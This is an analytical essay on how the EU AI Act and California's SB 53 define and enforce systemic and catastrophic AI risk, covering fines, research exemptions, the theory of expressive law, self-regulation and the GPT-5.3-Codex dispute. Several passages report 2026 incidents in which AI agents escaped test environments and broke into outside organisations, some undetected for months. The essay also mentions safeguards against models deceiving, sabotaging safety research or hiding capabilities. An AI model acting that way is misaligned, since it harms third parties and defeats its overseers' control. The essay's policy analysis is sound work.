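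Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million. At a turnover of €500 million or less, the cap is €15 million, which could in theory be several times a start-up's yearly turnover, although the fine has to be proportionate.

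Under California's SB 53, the same company, with €20 billion in turnover, would face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.005 per cent of its turnover if, for simplicity, a euro is worth a dollar. The state would have to prove 600 violations to match the EU maximum. Even if a court counted each day without a framework as a new violation, the penalties for a full year would total at most $365 million.

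Before it can fine a provider, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The amount must reflect the gravity and duration of the breach, and the Commission must take account of commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

The same maximum fine applies if a provider intentionally or negligently gives an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information, or denies the Commission access to a model for an evaluation. The Commission would not have to show that any risk was systemic to prove either breach. Like California's attorney general, it may find procedural breaches the easiest to establish.

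### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped test environments in summer 2026. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies.

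On the same day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". Constantin (2026) adds in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office had requested information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of customers' use of models. Virkkunen did not name the companies. According to the Euronews report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

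Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its sources expected proceedings to open in December or perhaps January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson, however, said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. At that point the Commission had used its power to demand information from the two companies, but it had not announced a formal case against either or found that either had broken the Act.

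The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. The answer could matter legally, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market. But it would not necessarily decide the case, because a provider has to assess possible risks. Even if an agent attacked only American companies, the attacks could still be evidence that its developer had overlooked a danger to European ones.

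Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would have to show that the Act applies to internal research, but not that the agents caused large-scale harm.

### Whether the Act covers testing before release

Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point to an exemption for research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy and AI governance, identifies two provisions. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and Article 2(8) takes such activities out of the Act's scope. Read literally, these provisions mean that an unreleased model being tested is not a general-purpose model under the Act, so it cannot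 be one with systemic risk, and its developer owes none of the duties in Article 55.

Other parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with so broad an exemption. Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's "development", and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* says that systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model". The duty to notify can also begin before training ends, which would be odd if the Act did not apply before release.

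The Commission builds on these passages in its guidelines. It considers a model's lifecycle to start with the main training run, and the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously from then on. It treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, whether that happens before or after the first release. If a company sells a chatbot and then trains the underlying model further to make it a better hacking agent, the agent is, on the Commission's reading, a new stage of a model already on the market, so the research exemption no longer applies.

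The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, also takes a broad view of internal use. It says that a provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. An exception for some purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. This could help the Commission if a company's staff in the EU were already working with the model. A safety test in a closed environment is much harder to describe as putting a system into service.

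The exception in Article 2(8) for "testing in real world conditions" fits poorly when an agent accidentally escapes a simulation and reaches the open internet. The Act uses that phrase for the deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation.

The outcome may therefore depend on which models were involved. The Commission has a strong argument if an agent ran on a model already for sale in the EU, or on a later version of one. The wording of the exemption favours the company if it had trained an entirely new model and not released it anywhere. The guidelines cannot settle the matter because they do not bind providers or the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act.

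If the lawyers are right, the EU duties begin too late to help prevent some accidents, because a company can run a powerful new model for months before releasing it. SB 53 avoids this problem because some of its duties cover models that a company uses only internally.

### Does the Act institutionalise uncertainty?

Some legal scholars object more fundamentally that the term at the centre of this system has no settled content. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty about AI risks, making it a permanent part of the law, rather than resolving it. On this account, the definition of high-impact capabilities is circular because it refers to whatever the most advanced models can do. The computing threshold is based on past models and does not identify the harms that the law is meant to prevent. It can also misclassify models, since a smaller model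 might be dangerous inside critical infrastructure while a larger one might pose no systemic risk.

Carey cites an example from EU fishing law. Regulators set rules on the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape and stocks would recover. Scientists later questioned whether it was wise to catch the larger fish, since removing them damaged the genetic stock. The science behind a precise rule had changed, and Carey worries that the law on AI depends on science that is even less settled.

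The example shows that a clear rule can be a bad one, but not that it is unenforceable. An AI company can add up its training operations, just as a fishing crew could measure its nets. Carey concedes that the Act offers "a type of procedural predictability", which is enough for a company to know when it must notify the Commission and when the Article 55 duties begin.

The Act also provides a way to correct each kind of error. The Commission can designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, and the provider of a harmless larger model can try to rebut the presumption. But the Commission has to notice the smaller model first, and the provider of the harmless one owes the full set of duties until the Commission accepts its rebuttal.

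Carey also objects that the Act judges models only in retrospect, since nobody can measure a model's capabilities until people have begun to use it. This is true of capabilities, but a company that plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations can tell in advance that its model will fall under the presumption, and the guidelines expect it to say so then. The circular definition also has the advantage of keeping pace with the best models, which a fixed list of dangerous abilities would not do.

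The computing threshold stays fixed unless the Commission changes it. Carey expected the Commission to amend it often, but the official text as of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. As training runs grow, the presumption will apply to more models that are far from the most advanced. That could burden smaller companies and the officials who read their notifications, but the duties would remain just as binding on the leading companies.

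Carey also criticizes the Act for putting systemic-risk duties on the providers of models and not on other firms that build systems from them. If a hospital software company builds a triage tool on a leading model, the model's provider owes the Article 55 duties and the software company does not. The Act partly closes this gap by requiring the provider to assess risks from the "use" of its model, including use by its customers. A customer can also complain to the Commission if it thinks the provider has broken the rules. But the provider may know little about how a particular hospital relies on the tool, and the company that does know has no duty to assess systemic risk.

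Carey's argument is stronger on the content of the duty to mitigate. A provider can know when the duty applies and still be unsure which harms to work on and how much safety is enough. This uncertainty is a weakness, and a provider might argue in court that it violates the EU principle of legal certainty.

### Can providers exploit the wording?

Theodoros Karathanasis, a research fellow at the Chair AI Regulation in Grenoble, thinks providers could benefit from this ambiguity. According to *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, the Chair's summary of his 2025 paper, terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" in Article 3(65) are unclear and repetitive. They allow two readings of where a systemic risk comes from and how far it must affect the EU market. A provider might then admit that a risk is serious but deny that it is "systemic", or argue that it fits none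 of the categories in the Code of Practice.

"High-impact" and "significant impact" are easy to confuse. "High-impact" describes a model's capabilities and determines whether the model is in the tier. "Significant impact" describes a risk's effect on the Union market and helps determine which risks the provider must mitigate. A provider that successfully argues that a risk has no significant impact is still in the tier, so it must still test its model, report incidents and protect the weights.

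A provider could still escape the duty to mitigate a particular risk by arguing that the risk is not systemic, and for some harms this looks plausible. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Large-scale discrimination and false information invented by chatbots may not qualify, because much weaker models cause them too. Recital 110 supports the opposite conclusion, since its examples of systemic risk include the dissemination of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". But a court can use a recital only to interpret an unclear article, not to override its wording, so the provider would have a serious argument. The argument would be weaker for an autonomous cyberattack or expert help with a biological weapon, where the danger grows with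 the model's capability.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, does not define "systemic risk", as Carey notes. It instead lists four categories of systemic risk that very large platforms and search engines must identify and mitigate: the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, risks to civic debate and elections, and harm to minors and people's well-being. Hacker and colleagues consider this the better approach. A platform that ignores a danger to elections cannot claim that the DSA doesn't cover elections, whereas an AI provider can dispute whether the danger is specific to advanced models. The AI Act's open definition is more useful for harms that its drafters did not foresee. For example, an AI agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company does not fit easily into the DSA's categories, but it could be evidence of a systemic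 risk under Article 3(65) of the AI Act.

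## The view that the terms mainly signal concern and set agendas

People who hold this view accept that the AI statutes impose duties, but they think the duties matter less than the message the statutes send. When a legislature defines "catastrophic risk" or "systemic risk", it shows that it takes the danger seriously and gives later lawmakers a phrase to reuse. If they are right, most of the terms' effects will appear in later bills, company habits and public debate rather than in penalties.

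Some legal scholars approve of such laws because they see an expressive function in law, meaning that a law can change behaviour through what it says. Others criticise them as symbolic legislation, which calms the public while companies carry on as before. The first theory predicts new habits and perhaps more law after a law passes, while the second predicts that public pressure will fade.

### Laws that change behaviour by making statements

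The best-known version of the approving theory comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *On the Expressive Function of Law*, Sunstein (1996) distinguishes law's role in "making statements" from its role in controlling behaviour directly, and focuses on statements meant to change social norms. Even a littering ban that police rarely enforce can work this way, because people come to see littering as shameful and disapprove of those who litter. Sunstein adds that legislators should not enact a legal statement that has bad consequences, however noble it sounds.

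For AI developers, the norm would be that a responsible company studies catastrophic risk and publishes its findings. It is hard to tell whether a company follows this norm out of conviction or for fear of a penalty. The clearest tests are the clauses of SB 53 that carry no penalty, such as one that encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. If companies send in such reports, the law's message is probably part of the reason.

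Richard McAdams, a law professor at Chicago, has proposed two other mechanisms, coordination and information. In *Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) named the coordination theory after the "focal point" that a law can provide. The theory applies when people mainly want to do what everyone else is doing. The University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* gives the example of a one-way traffic sign, which drivers would have reason to follow even without fines because driving against the traffic is dangerous. As McAdams and Nadler explain in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, the effect does not depend on sanctions or on respect for the law, but the parties must have some common incentive to coordinate.

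That condition matters for AI. Suppose two developers are choosing a format for their safety documents, and each gains 8 points if they choose the same format and 3 if they do not. Once a law describes one format, each expects the other to use it, so each does best by using it too. Suppose instead that they are deciding whether to delay a release for six more weeks of testing. If both delay, each gains 8, and if neither does, each gains 4. If only one delays, it gains 1 and its rival gains 10. Each developer does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, since 10 is more than 8 and 4 is more than 1, so a law that merely recommends a delay would not change the result.

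So the terms could plausibly standardise documents, definitions and tests without much enforcement, but they are unlikely to slow a race. In summer 2026, a Google DeepMind employee made a similar point about voluntary pauses, arguing that only the leading companies are in a position to ease off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Under McAdams's information theory, a law changes behaviour by revealing what legislators know or believe. A company director who had dismissed loss of control as science fiction might reconsider after a legislature held hearings on the risk and put it in a statute. This effect should be weak on leading developers, who know far more about their models than legislators do, and stronger on insurers, investors and firms that buy AI products.

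Nadler (2017) cautions in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups* that all these mechanisms depend partly on people's commitments to their social groups, because people usually respond to a law as group members. An engineer whose colleagues see SB 53 as a sensible minimum will probably treat its terms differently from one whose colleagues see it as paperwork, even though the statute binds both their employers.

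### Laws that reassure the public

The political scientist Murray Edelman was less hopeful about laws of this kind. His *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) examined the conditions under which the public stays quiet while government makes policy on business regulation. According to a passage quoted in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010), a blog post on his work, legal symbols that reassure people that a threat is under control indirectly let organised groups claim more resources than they otherwise could. One of Edelman's examples was the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, which emphasised public service most when it was allowing owners to concentrate their control of an area.

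Applied to AI, the theory predicts that developers would point to SB 53 as proof that the state had catastrophic risk under control, voters would lose interest, and companies would build more dangerous models with less opposition. The act's weak minimum standards make this prediction plausible. But the public, or at least organised campaigners, did not lose interest. In January 2026, the month the act took effect, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) assessed a proposed ballot measure to create an independent commission with authority to regulate frontier AI companies. Illinois passed its stricter law that summer.

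John Dwyer, a professor of environmental law, described a different failure in a 1990 article on the "pathology" of symbolic legislation. Giovinazzo, in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*, quotes his complaint that parts of the Clean Air Act were "more symbolic than functional". Congress had set the goal of an environment free of risk without explaining how to reach it. For example, under the Act's section on hazardous air pollutants, the Environmental Protection Agency issued standards for only seven substances in two decades, according to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992). In 1990 Congress rewrote the section and ordered standards for more than 100 named pollutants.

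Dwyer's criticism fits SB 53 poorly. The Clean Air Act required too much, whereas a company can satisfy most of SB 53 by writing documents and keeping the promises in them. The criticism fits the EU AI Act better, because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. If the EU follows the pattern Dwyer described, the Commission will enforce the duties to notify, test and report, and will seldom try to prove that a provider failed to mitigate risks.

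The history of the Clean Air Act also offers some support to the approving theory. Congress eventually replaced its vague goal with specific duties, so the earlier text may have kept the subject on the agenda. Even so, going twenty years with almost no standards did the public serious harm.

### What California's legislators said they were doing

SB 53 begins with sixteen findings, several of which read like plans for later laws. In the unofficial full text, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature finds that legislation is needed to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks". It says that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". It also says that it intends "to create more transparency" and that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care, which comes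 close to admitting that the act would not make models safe by itself.

The findings draw on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047. The experts recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". According to Government Technology, they wrote that California could shape the conversation on AI policy and "provide a blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders".

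The fullest defence of SB 53 as a first step is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The paper describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act too early may entrench policies that do not work, while those who wait may leave society unprotected when a serious danger arrives. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks for later policies. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check those disclosures. The co-authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped to lead the 2025 report and has since joined Anthropic, so the defence comes partly from people who helped to design the approach.

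Even on that account, the act does more than signal concern, because the evidence is supposed to come from transparency reports, incident reports and risk summaries that companies are legally required to produce. If developers could safely ignore those duties, legislators could not count on getting the evidence. This type of agenda-setting law therefore depends on enforceable duties, even though its supporters may be tempted to treat them as secondary.

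### The federal act of 2022

Congress had already passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which does little except define a danger and order studies of it. The act, part of the defence authorisation law of December 2022, defines "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale, and "existential risk" as the potential for human extinction. It directs the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of such risks over the next thirty years, including threats from emerging technologies, and to prepare a strategy for protecting civilians. Its duties fall on federal officials, so a company cannot violate it by building a dangerous model.

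The act did produce an assessment, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024. It treated AI as one of six hazards, which also included nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

There is little sign that the federal definitions influenced the state AI laws. SB 53's findings cite the California experts and hearings before the state legislature, and do not mention the 2022 act. The scale is also very different, since an incident that injures 51 people would not set back civilisation. A definition that depends on the fate of civilisation is of little use to an official deciding whether a company should have filed a report. The 2022 act is the clearest example of a signalling statute on this subject, and its record suggests that putting a term in a statute does not by itself make other legislators use it.

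### How California's definition travelled

California's definition has been much more successful. Its drafters reached it by bargaining. In July 2025 the bill's threshold was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final act lowers the first figure to 50 and counts serious injuries as well as deaths. By September legislators had also merged a separate term, "dangerous capabilities", into "catastrophic risk", according to the committee's *SB 53*. There is no scientific reason to draw the line at 50 rather than 100, but a focal point does not need one, just as drivers can keep to either side of the road as long as they all choose the same side.

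New York provides the best evidence of a focal effect. Its legislators replaced their own term, "critical harm", with California's wording. Illinois then used the same definition. A company operating in all three states can now run one set of assessments, and a court in one state can look at how courts elsewhere have read the same words.

Developers had an interest in that result. OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, but it later backed the laws in New York and Illinois, according to The Next Web. The company calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules while Congress argues, and those rules eventually become a national standard. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who has followed OpenAI's lobbying, replied that this "seems kinda like normal federalism".

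An admirer of Edelman would point out that when New York dropped its old wording, it also lowered the RAISE Act's penalties and removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. California's term spread as part of a package that the industry found easier to accept. But Illinois took the same definition and added audits, so adopting the term did not commit a state to California's weaker duties.

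The definition also does not explain everything these laws have in common. CSIS found that American and international proposals repeatedly include a safety framework, public disclosure of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, so California's legislators were partly writing existing practice into law. California's term spread to two other states, but none of the three adopted the EU's "systemic risk".

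### Congress and preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject altogether. Preemption matters to this view because Congress could adopt California's term and abolish the duties California attaches to it in the same bill. The term would then have greatly influenced policy, but state officials would have lost their current power to enforce those duties.

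In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a spending bill containing a moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Trump administration has kept trying to stop the states from acting alone, but in August 2026 The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that would have gone well beyond SB 53. It would have required developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme before releasing them. The bill uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 but has its own list of dangers, including loss of control and scheming by AI systems.

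Some safety advocates, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, did not want Congress to copy California's SB 53. The group's paper *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the act has no provision for emergencies. If the government learned that a catastrophe was imminent, the paper argued, officials would need legal authority to respond quickly, and transparency rules would not give them any.

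SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the rule is at least equivalent and is "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk". California thus uses its own term to test federal law, although Congress is free to ignore that test. Newsom has asked Congress and the president to adopt the state's newer proposals or treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A federal floor would still let states add stricter duties.

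### OpenAI's request and the auditor laws

On 21 August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The company's proposed wording covers conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, and it sets no minimum number of casualties or billion-dollar threshold.

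A year earlier, OpenAI had lobbied against the bill and warned Newsom in a public letter that small companies often cannot afford to comply. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thinks the new rules could form a "moat" around established developers for that reason. Kimura also thinks the protections may be necessary and sees no contradiction between the two views.

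OpenAI asked for amendments to SB 53 rather than a new law, which fits the signalling view. The act had become the obvious place to put further duties, much as a focal-point theorist would expect. But OpenAI did not get the amendments at once, and four weeks later the governor was still asking whether to widen the definition of a critical safety incident.

In September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a framework for certifying "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with the expertise to judge an AI system's safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill, which would have set up a seven-member commission to write one set of standards for minimum compliance with the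 law and a more demanding set for advanced safety. That version stated that failing to meet a standard would not by itself create liability.

Newsom then issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which sets deadlines in May and December 2027 for the Government Operations Agency to carry out the new laws. In the order, he also asked for advice on whether the state should require large developers to host these auditors in their laboratories. California was thus preparing a supply of qualified auditors before it had decided to require anyone to hire them.

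### The recommendations of November 2026

The governor's order also asked about a "kill switch" for frontier models and a definition of critical safety incidents that covers recent losses of control. The Government Operations Agency responded in a report on 18 November, after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report's main proposals. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing from training to release, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

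Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists more detailed proposals. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, so that auditors would not depend on the goodwill of the companies they audit. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

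If legislators accept these proposals, they will fill the largest gap in SB 53, which is that each developer sets its own standard. They will also have to specify when the shutdown power applies. Developers would contest the meaning of that provision far harder than a $1 million penalty, because an order to switch off a developer's main product could cost it billions of dollars.

None of this was law in early December. Wolffe (2026) reported on 1 December, in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that Newsom planned another executive order to help agencies prepare for them. A special session would let new laws take effect immediately, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably be the one to decide whether to call it. He has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

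### Did the wording or the incidents cause these changes?

The dates help separate the two causes. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in late July 2026, and other companies disclosed similar incidents soon after.

| Development | Date in 2026 | Before or after the disclosures | Relation to SB 53's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York amends the RAISE Act | March | Before | Adopts the definition of catastrophic risk |
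| Assembly committee hears SB 813, which the Senate had already passed by 31 votes to 7 | 1 July | Before | Refers more broadly to safety, reliability and security |
| Illinois enacts SB 315 | 6 July | Before | Adopts the definition and adds audits |
| OpenAI asks for amendments | August | After | Proposes a new kind of incident with no casualty or damage threshold |
| Newsom's executive order | September | After | Asks about widening "critical safety incident" |
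| State recommendations | November | After | Propose state standards in place of the developers' own |

New York and Illinois most likely adopted the definition because California had, and the companies' wish for uniform rules probably helped. The incidents cannot be the reason, since both states had acted before anyone outside the companies knew about the intrusion.

The incidents matter much more for the later proposals. Newsom's order refers to AI agents that hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months", and to apparent attempts to use AI to create bioweapons. OpenAI did not ask California to cover models still in training until two of its own models had escaped a test environment. California might well have reached the same proposals without the incidents, but probably not within four months.

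Many of the ideas predated both the incidents and SB 53. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that the governor's order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, including the kill switch. Audits and protection for contractors, which legislators had cut from SB 53, returned in the November report. In June 2026, before the disclosures, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei was calling for mandatory testing and for the power to block the release of unsafe models. The incidents gave politicians a reason to take up proposals they had previously rejected.

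SB 53's wording affected which amendments people asked for. According to The Next Web, the act did not require anyone to disclose the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Because the act precisely defined a critical safety incident, critics could identify what the definition left out, and both OpenAI and the governor focused on it. Under a vaguer law, they might have argued about whether it already covered the intrusion.

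The same fact is a problem for Carnegie's account of SB 53 as a source of evidence. The events that changed the debate became public through voluntary disclosures rather than through the act's reporting system. Reports to Cal OES are exempt from the state's public records law, and the agency's first public summary is not due until 2027, by which time the state had already published its recommendations. Cal OES advised on those recommendations, so confidential reports may have influenced them, but outsiders cannot check.

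## The view that developers decide what the terms mean

Under both SB 53 and the EU AI Act, a developer sets the capability threshold at which extra safeguards apply, tests its own model against that threshold and interprets the results. Supporters of this view conclude that the developer's documents determine what "catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk" mean in practice. Whether courts and regulators have to accept those documents is a question of deference, the weight they give to someone else's reading of a term or assessment of the facts. SB 53 does not require courts to defer to developers, but it gives them few other standards to apply.

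### What SB 53 leaves open

Before the final vote on SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" and noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for a developer's disclosures.

Suppose one company applies special safeguards once a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, and another waits until a model can help an expert design a new one. A model that can help the novice but not the expert needs special safeguards only at the first company. Both companies comply with SB 53 if they follow their own frameworks.

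The developer also influences when it must publish a new transparency report. SB 53 requires one for a "substantially modified" model, and the framework must describe how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial enough. A developer that sets a high threshold could update a model many times without publishing another report, although a court could still find that it had interpreted the statutory phrase too narrowly.

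A developer cannot change the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, but it can work from a different one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, refers to risks of more than 50 "fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage. SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths. OpenAI introduces its figures with the word "including" and says the document covers catastrophic risks as California defines them, so it may not have meant to leave injuries out. A court would apply the statute either way, but the staff who assess a model use the company's document, and they could overlook an accident that would injure 200 people and kill ten.

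Developers also have some protection when they describe their own conduct, because the ban on false statements excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. According to the committee, legislators added this exception late to address opponents' concerns. It does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework.

The difference matters when a framework is ambiguous. Suppose a company promises an "independent review" of its safeguards, assigns it to a separate team of its own employees, and announces that it has followed its framework. The announcement is probably lawful if the company sincerely and reasonably believed an internal team could be independent. But a court that took "independent" to mean "from outside the company" could still find that the company broke its framework.

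### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice gives providers a similar role but a stricter procedure. A provider that signs the code's safety and security chapter must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The provider sets risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one above the level the model has reached. It also writes acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough, and must justify them and allow a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria, the provider may not proceed until it has reduced the risk.

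Published frameworks show how much this procedure leaves to the company. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) on the website of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines the tiers, lists the mitigations for each and describes how the developer judges whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework also has tiers, but its section on mitigations does not assign particular safeguards to each. The company "tailors" its measures to the model "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

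Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, along with later updates and a report on each model. They do not need the office's approval before a release, but the European Commission can challenge their judgement because Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires them to mitigate systemic risks. Suppose one provider accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance that its model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack, and another accepts only 1 in 100,000. California could not object to the first figure if the company followed its framework, but the Commission could demand further measures. The Act sets no acceptable probability, so the Commission would have to explain why 1 in 1,000 was too high.

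OpenAI uses one public document as both its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a fuller framework under the EU code. In it, OpenAI calls risks under either law "systemic". The two statutory definitions differ a great deal, but the company now uses one set of categories and tiers for both.

### Theories of self-regulation

There are respectable reasons for letting companies write their own rules. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) compared three ways to regulate a company. A government can specify the equipment or methods the company must use, set a result it must achieve, or require it to study its own risks and plan for them. They argued that the last approach suits industries in which companies differ widely and officials cannot easily measure the result. In food safety, for example, a processing plant identifies the steps at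 which contamination could occur and sets limits for each, because its managers know the production line better than an inspector does.

AI fits half of this description. Nobody can directly measure how far a company has reduced the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the technology changes faster than most agencies can write rules. The Ziosi paper defends SB 53 partly on the ground that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. But the handful of companies that train the largest models are much more alike than the thousands of plants that process food, so a common standard would be easier to write. Food inspectors can also test the product for bacteria, while California has no comparable test of whether a developer's plan works.

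In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stricter arrangement, which they called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them or sends them back, and the state can punish a company that breaks them. They also wanted public interest groups to have access to the agency's information and a right to take part, to keep the agency from growing too close to the industry. SB 53 lets the state punish a company that breaks its own rules but does not require an agency to approve them, and an outside group can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue. The EU is closer to the model because the Commission can challenge a framework's content, although it does not have to approve the framework in advance.

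The sociologist Lauren Edelman was more sceptical of such arrangements. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that companies help create the meaning of the laws that regulate them. When a law is ambiguous, companies respond with policies, offices and procedures that look like compliance. Over time, judges come to treat these as evidence that the company has obeyed the law. Her main example was American employment law, in which courts increasingly credited employers for having anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures without checking whether they worked.

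Some of this has already happened with AI. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Experts also move between the companies and the public bodies that oversee them. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie paper, one has since joined Cal OES, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. Company terminology can reach officials through such moves, though this does not make the experts' advice wrong.

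Edelman's theory may nevertheless apply better to the EU than to California. Congress had banned discrimination, so judges who accepted a grievance procedure as proof of compliance replaced a substantive rule with a procedural one. SB 53 has no substantive safety rule for company procedures to replace. Article 55 does, and it could lose much of its force if the Commission came to accept well-organised risk tiers as proof that a provider had mitigated its risks.

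### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. A model reaches that level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

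The High label triggers several safeguards, including a set for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, says this set is meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had broken a commitment that SB 53 made binding.

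OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, OpenAI conceded that the framework's existing wording "is ambiguous" and could be read to require the safeguards whenever the company used a High cyber model internally. It said it had meant to require them only when this capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI said the safeguards were not required for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model had not shown such autonomy.

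The two readings give different duties for the same model:

| Model used inside OpenAI | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability, clearly no long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |
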